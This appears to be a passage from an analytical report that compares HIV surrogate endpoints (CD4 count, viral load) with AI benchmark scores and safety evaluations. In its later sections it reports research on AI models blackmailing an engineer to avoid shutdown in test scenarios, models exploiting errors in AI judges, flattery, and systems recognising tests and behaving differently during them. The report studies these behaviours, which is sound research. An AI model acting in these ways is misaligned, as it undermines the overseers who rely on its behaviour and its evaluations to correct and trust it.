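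The following year, Hughes, Daniels and colleagues (1998) examined the same 15 trials at both levels in *CD4 cell count as a surrogate endpoint in HIV clinical trials*. On average, the six-month change in CD4 count explained only 16% of the treatment effect on AIDS or death (interval 7% to 26%) and 10% of the effect on death alone. Yet the association across trials was significant for both outcomes. They called the count a weak surrogate with some value for screening drugs and preliminary approval. That seems a fair reading, and it is more favorable to the CD4 count than Fleming's tally.

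### How viral load won acceptance

By then drug developers had largely turned to viral load, the amount of HIV RNA in the blood. It is an appealing surrogate in trials of antiviral drugs because it measures the virus that the drugs attack.

In July 1997 FDA asked its advisers whether viral load could replace AIDS and death as the endpoint in trials supporting full approval. According to FDA's *Antiretroviral Drugs Using Plasma HIV RNA Measurements*, scientists from companies, universities and government had analysed more than 5,000 patients from several trials. Patients with larger early falls in viral load were less likely to progress or die, across a range of starting counts, previous treatments and current drugs. The advisers agreed that a reduction in viral load over about 24 weeks could support accelerated approval and suppression lasting at least 48 weeks could support full approval.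 They also wanted changes in CD4 count to be consistent with the viral load result. Feasibility also mattered, because combination therapy had made AIDS so much rarer that FDA no longer thought it practical to require a clinical endpoint trial for every drug.

An association among patients is limited support for a surrogate, because people who take their pills reliably may have both lower viral loads and better health for other reasons. FDA's *Human Immunodeficiency Virus-1 Infection* (2015) lists later evidence that is less open to this objection. In an analysis of 12 trials with clinical endpoints, a roughly threefold difference in viral load between groups was associated with less disease progression. In a randomized trial called SMART, people who kept the virus continuously suppressed did better than people who paused treatment until their CD4 counts fell. FDA now calls viral load a validated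 surrogate for antiretroviral drugs. It adds that all 13 drugs given accelerated approval on 24-week results since 1997 later showed lasting suppression at 48 weeks. This supports using the shorter measurement, but it doesn't test whether viral load predicts clinical outcomes.

A meta-analysis published in 2000 covered 13,045 people in all 16 randomized trials of drugs in zidovudine's class that had measured viral load at 24 weeks. Among the 3,146 people with both measurements at that point, each tenfold fall in viral load was associated with a 51% lower hazard of AIDS or death (interval 41% to 59%), and each 33% rise in CD4 count with a 20% lower hazard (17% to 24%). Each marker predicted outcomes independently of the other. Across the randomized comparisons, differences in each marker were associated with differences in outcome when analyzed separately, but only the CD4 change remained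 significant when both were in the same model.

Viral load looked like the stronger marker in patients, but the supposedly discredited CD4 count better predicted clinical differences between treatments. This is weak evidence that CD4 is the better surrogate, because the two markers tend to move together and a model can't easily separate them using a handful of comparisons among similar drugs. The researchers judged both imperfect because treatment comparisons with similar marker differences could have quite different clinical results. Researchers were still studying the strength of the link in 2008, when Mills, Kelly and colleagues (2008) set out to measure it for combination therapy in *Antiretroviral effects on HIV‐1 RNA, CD4 cell count and progression to AIDS*. Governments and licensing bodies had by then adopted both markers.

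Viral load has also failed as a surrogate for a different outcome, the transmission of HIV from mother to child. *Considerations in the Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (De Gruttola, Clax and colleagues, 2001) describes a trial in which zidovudine during pregnancy cut transmission from 22.6% to 7.6%. At delivery, treated mothers had a viral load only 1.7 times lower than mothers on placebo, and this difference explained less than 20% of the protection. Someone judging the drug by viral load would have expected very little from it. In a later trial of a shorter course, the estimate of the proportion explained was about 80%, with an interval from 36% to 336%, so it was no more stable here than elsewhere.

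### How much benefit 30 cells should have brought

These results allow an illustrative estimate of what Concorde's CD4 gap predicted. The estimate assumes a starting count of about 450, which makes 30 extra cells a rise of nearly 7%. It also assumes that the 20% reduction per 33% rise scales down in proportion, and that a difference between randomized groups means the same as a difference between patients. The predicted hazard ratio is then 0.80 raised to the power ln(1.067)/ln(1.33), or 0.95.

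The trial-level model of Daniels and Hughes gives a much larger benefit for the same gap.

| Source of the estimate | Hazard or risk ratio for AIDS or death | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Patient-level association in the 2000 meta-analysis | 0.95 | 0.94 to 0.96 |
| Trial-level model, Daniels and Hughes | 0.77 | 0.62 to 0.95 |
| Concorde's actual result | 1.01 | 0.82 to 1.24 |

If the true benefit was 5%, Concorde was far too small to detect it. A trial would need about 12,000 cases of AIDS or death to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small, and Concorde had 347. On this estimate, the CD4 count correctly indicated the direction of the effect, but people expected far too much from a small rise. However, the 20% figure holds viral load constant. Zidovudine also lowers viral load somewhat, so the full expected benefit would have been larger than 5%.

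The trial-level prediction of 0.77 fits worse, since it lies outside Concorde's interval. But the prediction also has a wide interval. Allowing for the uncertainty in both, Concorde's result differs from the prediction by roughly 1.7 standard errors, about the same as for the worst-predicted of the 24 comparisons in the original analysis. The American trials also counted events over two years, when zidovudine's temporary benefit would still have shown, while Concorde followed most people for longer.

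The claim that CD4 "failed" in Concorde is therefore too broad. The trial is good evidence that a statistically significant rise in CD4 count does not prove a worthwhile, lasting benefit. But the pooled trials suggest that changes in CD4 count are related to changes in health, and Concorde is weak evidence against that.

### Interleukin-2 and early combination therapy

All of these estimates come from antiviral drugs, mostly from a single class. Interleukin-2, an immune signalling protein, raises CD4 counts differently, by making the cells multiply. Two large trials, ESPRIT and SILCAAT, compared antiretroviral therapy with and without it in 5,806 people over seven to eight years. The interleukin-2 groups averaged 159 more CD4 cells in ESPRIT and 53 more in SILCAAT. *Interleukin-2 therapy in patients with HIV infection* (2009) reports hazard ratios for opportunistic disease or death of 0.94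 (0.75 to 1.16) in ESPRIT and 0.91 (0.70 to 1.18) in SILCAAT.

ESPRIT was a far harder test of CD4 count than Concorde, because the CD4 gap between its groups was about five times as large and lasted for years. The investigators had predicted a hazard ratio of 0.74 from that gap, according to *Major studies rule out any benefit of Interleukin-2 (IL-2)*, Geffen's report from the conference where they presented the results. That is just outside the confidence interval they observed. They suggested that the additional cells might not work like ordinary ones, or that side effects had cancelled a benefit. Serious adverse events were 23% more frequent with interleukin-2. Viral load did not differ between the groups, so anyone relying on it would have correctly expected no benefit.

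The two trials support Ellenberg's warning about intervention classes. FDA's 2015 guidance limits the use of viral load as a surrogate by excluding treatments that have no antiviral mechanism and aim only to repair the immune damage. Setting such limits in advance is harder. De Gruttola and colleagues wrote that investigators must define which treatments count as similar and set rules for which trials to include. They also warned that predictions become unreliable when a new treatment's effect on the surrogate is at the edge of the range observed in earlier trials. ESPRIT's CD4 difference of 159 cells was more than twice the largest in the comparisons Daniels and Hughes had analysed.

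Early treatment did help people with HIV once better drugs were available. START, reported in *Initiation of Antiretroviral Therapy in Early Asymptomatic HIV Infection* (2015), enrolled 4,684 people with CD4 counts above 500. Half began combination therapy at once, and the rest waited until their count fell to 350 or they developed AIDS. After an interim analysis, the trial's monitoring board recommended offering treatment to everyone. The hazard ratio for serious illness or death with immediate treatment was 0.43 (0.30 to 0.62), according to the NHS summary of the results, with 96 cases in the deferred group. Concorde's finding against early treatment had applied only to zidovudine used alone. START does not show that the CD4 count was a good surrogate, because it compared two times of starting treatment, and suppressing the virus could have helped in ways other than raising the count. Its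 participants also began with counts so high that a doctor going by CD4 cells alone would have seen little reason to treat them.

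## Applying the same test to AI capability and safety measures

A few researchers have recently applied the theory of surrogate endpoints to AI. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, builds on Daniels and Hughes to ask when a company can release a change to an AI product based on a test score. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, cite Prentice, Fleming and DeMets, and treat ratings of how an AI agent works as surrogates for the quality of what it produces. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, mentions the theory briefly in an argument about safety tests. None of them uses Concorde as an example, so this report's comparison with that trial extends their work.

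A change to an AI system corresponds to the treatment, a test score to the surrogate, and the system's behaviour or benefit in use to the clinical endpoint. Applying the test requires a set of past changes for which someone has measured the effects on both the score and the outcome in use, and such evidence is scarce. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) argues that developers rarely check benchmarks against the outcomes they are assumed to represent.

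Developers more often check whether a score agrees with human ratings, or whether it ranks models in the same order as people do. A score that passes these checks resembles a prognostic marker. Yan and colleagues ran a stricter check of this kind on 1,255 attempts by AI agents to write a software test that exposes a known bug. A useful test should fail on the faulty code, keep failing after unrelated changes, and pass once the bug is fixed. The agents could see only whether their test failed on the faulty code. Of the 722 tests that did fail on it, 28.8% met all three conditions.

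The researchers then asked AI judges to rate how each agent had worked. Ratings from four smaller judges added no detectable information beyond the visible result and the cost of the run. Ratings from the largest judge improved the chance of ranking a good run above a bad one by about 5 percentage points. This shows that a rating can help predict how one run will turn out, but not that a change to the agent that raises its ratings will also produce better tests, which is the question of trial-level surrogacy.

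### When a score is enough to release a change

Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, uses the example of an AI customer support agent. The score is the percentage of sampled replies that an AI judge marks as correct. The outcome is the percentage of customers whose problem is solved without a human taking over or the customer coming back within seven days. The company measures the effect on the outcome with an A/B test, randomly giving some users the new version of the agent and others the old one.

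Suppose that the company has done this for 200 past changes. On average they raised the score by 0.5 points and the outcome by 0.05 points. The true effects on the score have a standard deviation of 2 points and those on the outcome 0.3 points, and the score effects explain 60% of the variation in the outcome effects. The company now measures a new change's effect on the score, x, with a standard error of 1 point. If the effects follow a normal distribution, the expected effect on the outcome is

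m(x) = 0.05 + 0.093(x − 0.5),

with a standard deviation of about 0.22 points around it. A score gain of 2.94 points therefore predicts an outcome gain of about 0.28 points, which leaves a 10% chance that the change does no good or does harm. If the company accepts a 10% risk of error in either direction, the rule is as follows.

| Measured effect on the score | Decision | Share of changes |
|---|---|---|
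| +2.94 points or more | Release without an A/B test | 14% |
| Between −3.02 and +2.94 points | Run an A/B test | 80% |
| −3.02 points or less | Reject | 6% |

Even with a fairly good surrogate, the company has to test four out of five changes. If the score's standard error were 2 points instead of 1, the release threshold would rise to 5.18 points and the company would have to test even more. Most of the CD4 gaps that Daniels and Hughes analysed were also too small to rely on.

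Measurement error can also make a useful score look weak. In the example, the score explains 60% of the variation but would appear to explain only 24% in the raw data from past changes. Schultzberg corrects for this by subtracting the known measurement error from the variation in the data. Pooling different kinds of change can have the opposite effect and make a useless score look useful. He constructs two classes of intervention and the score predicts nothing within each, but their average effects differ so much that the score appears to explain 81% of the variation when they are combined. A company therefore has to define its classes before it looks at the results.

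More data does not correct a judge whose error rates differ between the two versions. Suppose a change raises the true share of correct replies from 63% to 65%. The judge passes 90% of correct replies from the old version but only 87% from the new one, perhaps because its style is unfamiliar, and wrongly passes 5% of incorrect replies from both. It will pass 58.55% of the old replies and 58.3% of the new ones. A real gain of 2 points then looks like a loss of 0.25 points, and a larger sample makes the company more confident in that wrong result.

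The information given to a judge also affects its ratings. When Yan and colleagues told their largest judge whether the agent's test had failed on the faulty code, its ratings predicted the hidden outcome much better. Someone unaware of the disclosure would have credited the improvement to the judge's reading of the agent's work. Concorde had a related problem, because knowing a patient's CD4 count may have influenced doctors' diagnoses of ARC.

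Schultzberg also tried the method on 183 experiments by Upworthy, a media site that had shown readers different headlines for the same article. An AI judge rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was how often readers clicked. Although the estimates were fairly precise, the score explained only 2.3% of the variation in outcome effects. The release threshold was 134 points on a 100-point scale, so every headline would have needed an A/B test. The result shows that the rule is suitably cautious when a score is uninformative. It is weak evidence about AI evaluation in general, because a clear headline is not necessarily one that people click on, and the experiments changed headlines, not an AI system.

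### Why audits have to continue after release

A company that adopts this rule stops collecting some of the evidence the rule depends on. It still measures outcomes for changes in the middle range, but not for those it releases on the score alone. If large score gains stopped leading to better outcomes, the remaining A/B tests might not reveal it.

Schultzberg's remedy is to randomly select some of the changes that qualify for release and A/B test them anyway. The selection has to be random so that the audited changes represent all those the company releases this way. If staff audited only the changes they had doubts about, they would learn little about the ones everyone trusted. The follow-up trials in the FDA's accelerated approval rule had a similar purpose, but they covered every drug whose benefit was still uncertain rather than a random sample.

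### More code, but how much more software?

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compares a proxy for productivity with later results in unusual detail. The study covered more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing and managing code. The proxy was the number of commits, or saved bundles of changes. The later results included the number of projects a developer worked on and the number of releases, or packaged versions of the software.

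The researchers matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from exactly a year earlier, because many apparent non-adopters in the same year might have been using AI privately. They compared how much each developer's output had changed from its earlier level, mainly 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Together, three generations of tools raised commits by 180%, projects by 50% and releases by 30%. The release figure counts no contribution from agents that work unattended, because they can't publish releases themselves. Excluding those agents, the rise in commits is about 140%.

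People may adopt a tool just as they are becoming busier, which would exaggerate its effect. Developers who adopted Docker, a tool without AI, had a lasting 23% rise in commits. Even if that whole rise came from developers being busier, it would explain only a small part of the increase seen with AI tools.

| Tool | Effect on commits | Effect on releases (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | +36% | +10% (2 to 18) |
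| Supervised agents, all | +109% | +20% (15 to 25) |
| Claude Code | +199% | +29% (17 to 41) |
| OpenAI Codex | +94% | 0% (−8 to 9) |
| GitHub Copilot agent | +43% | +1% (−15 to 17) |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to human bottlenecks, because someone still has to review the code, combine it with other work and decide to publish it. They estimate that extra code is a poor substitute for this effort, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. If 1% more code initially yielded 0.5% more output at the next stage, then in their model even an unlimited supply of code could raise that output by only 26% if human effort stayed the same.

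Delay probably explains some of the gap too. The effect on releases built up gradually after adoption, as one would expect if software takes months to finish. The proxy may also have changed, because coding agents tend to write longer code for the same purpose. This resembles the suggestion that zidovudine moved CD4 cells into the blood without adding to the body's total. The change in code length matters more for lines of code, which rose far more than commits did.

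Supervised agents raised both commits and releases by more than autocomplete did, and Claude Code had the largest effect on both, so these results don't show that commits failed as a surrogate. But anyone who assumed that releases would rise in proportion to commits would have greatly overestimated the benefit, much as people did with a gain of 30 CD4 cells. Commits almost doubled with Codex, with no detectable change in releases. Different people chose different tools, so the comparison between tools is only suggestive.

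Releases are themselves a proxy for software that people use. The researchers found more new apps across four app marketplaces, but total use of new apps during their first three months did not increase. They couldn't tell whether the additional apps were poor or people hadn't found them yet.

A medical example comes closer to a clinical endpoint. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, reanalysed a randomized trial of chatbots that help people identify a medical condition. The chatbots were right 95% of the time when given complete descriptions written by doctors. Members of the public who used the chatbots identified the condition only 34% of the time, no better than people without one.

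Raman and colleagues tried to explain the drop of 61 percentage points. Using patients' own descriptions instead of doctors' lowered accuracy from 95% to 83%, and replacing the single question with a conversation lowered it further, to 64%. A better benchmark could include both conditions. The remaining 30 points depended on what people did with the advice, which only a study of people can measure. This split comes from one trial and may differ elsewhere. The trial also doesn't show whether a chatbot with a higher benchmark score would have helped people more.

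### The same safety score from different training

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety experiment at Anthropic that comes closer to testing whether an improvement in a score carries over. The researchers wanted to stop the company's Claude models from misbehaving in fictional scenarios that offered an unethical way to achieve a goal. In one, a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22% of trials across three types of scenario.

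The researchers first trained the AI on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which it behaved well. This reduced the rate of misbehaviour only to 15%. Examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasoning reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of these reduced it to about 1%. But training on scenarios so similar to the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits that covered a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much less common.

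They then trained the model on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice. This improved the score on the original test by the same amount, using about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better in the audits. The two kinds of training thus had the same effect on the surrogate but different effects on a broader measure of behaviour. Ellenberg's warning about intervention classes applies here, as it did to interleukin-2, because a score that is informative about one training method may mislead about another.

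The boundaries of a class can be hard to identify. Claude had revised each piece of advice in the training data to fit Anthropic's written principles for Claude's character. When the researchers skipped this step, the model misbehaved in 19% of trials, even though the data still consisted of advice on the same kinds of dilemma. The audits are also a proxy, because they record behaviour in simulated situations rather than harm in actual use. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that neither the audits nor the original test can rule out dangerous behaviour elsewhere.

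Most safety benchmarks have had less scrutiny than this. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of them and found that only 79 (38%) based their definitions or proxies on an established framework, regulation or social standard. A benchmark that takes its definition of harm from a regulation can still fail to predict how much harm a system causes. The review also found that 68% tested only single exchanges, although many real uses involve longer conversations.

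Yu and colleagues show that similar scores can imply different risks. One model refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity. After adjusting for how often people make such requests, they estimated that the model would answer about 1 self-harm request and 7 hate or toxicity requests in every 100,000 queries. These rates estimate exposure, and the resulting harm may not be proportional to them.

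In reply to such criticism, Kaur argues that safety tests are informative about narrower claims. If a system responded harmfully to 1% of a certain kind of request, the chance of seeing no harmful response in 299 independent tests would be less than 5%, so a clean result is good evidence that the true rate is below 1%. This is a sound defence of testing for common harms. But as Kaur also says, a clean result supports a claim about real use only if the test requests resemble those people actually make and the system hasn't merely learned to pass the test.

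### Where the comparison with medicine weakens

HIV evolves in response to drugs, not blood tests, whereas AI developers often train a system to improve the score itself. This training can exploit errors in the score that hardly mattered before. Imagine a judge that scores 99% of a model's outputs correctly but gives its highest scores to the other 1%, which are bad. If training makes each of those bad outputs 1,000 times more likely relative to the others, about 91% of the outputs will be bad. The judge would have seemed excellent in a check of typical outputs before training.

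Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, offer a partial remedy. They first find out what a model would produce if trained against the current judge, and give extra weight to its less likely outputs. Experts label a sample of these, and the researchers use the labels to correct the judge before the real training begins. In experiments on clinical notes and on flattery of users, this reduced how much the model exploited the judge's errors, while labelling ordinary outputs did not. The theory assumes the judge already agrees fairly closely with the experts, which the researchers admit is usually impossible to verify.

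Better labels don't help if a system can recognise a test and behave differently during it. Kaur points out that many different tests may then provide little more information than one, since the same strategy determines all their results. The best solution is to measure the outcome in ordinary use, where there is no test to recognise. Schultzberg's random audits do this for outcomes such as whether a customer's problem was solved. They help much less with a system that misbehaves only on rare, high-stakes occasions.

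The gravest harms are also too rare and too destructive to serve as endpoints. Concorde's investigators could count cases of AIDS and deaths, but nobody can wait for a series of AI catastrophes to find out which scores predicted them. Running many tests doesn't solve the problem either. Kaur compares a given rate of harm with a rate half as high. If the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 tests with no harm observed would shift the odds between the two rates by less than a factor of two.

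Kaur proposes looking for tests that separate safe systems from dangerous ones more sharply. If a skilled attack succeeded against 90% of dangerous systems and 10% of safe ones, one failed attack would multiply the odds that a system is safe by nine. An ordinary benchmark would need about 4,400 clean results to match that if the harm rates were 1 in 1,000 for dangerous systems and 1 in 2,000 for safe ones. Learning the attack's two success rates is difficult because it requires examples of systems known to be dangerous in the relevant way. Researchers could also count less serious incidents, but these would be another surrogate and could mislead, as the milder CD4 thresholds did in Concorde.

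AI models also change faster than drug classes, so evidence from past models may not apply to the next one. Demirer and colleagues found that Claude Code's effect on early users' commits was fairly stable under two successive models in 2025, then rose sharply when Anthropic released a third that November. Schultzberg's rule assumes that the next change comes from the same population as the earlier ones, and he calls this the strongest assumption in his paper.

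Developers can gather evidence much faster than medical researchers. Daniels and Hughes had 24 comparisons from years of HIV trials, whereas a large software company might have hundreds of A/B tests and could keep replacing old ones with new ones. The estimates would still be rough. In Schultzberg's simulations with a 5% limit on harmful or useless releases, the rule exceeded the limit in 20% of cases when it was based on 100 past changes, and in 6% when it was based on 400. Most of a company's past changes are also likely to be small, such as a revised prompt, and may be of little use for predicting what will happen when the company replaces the underlying model.
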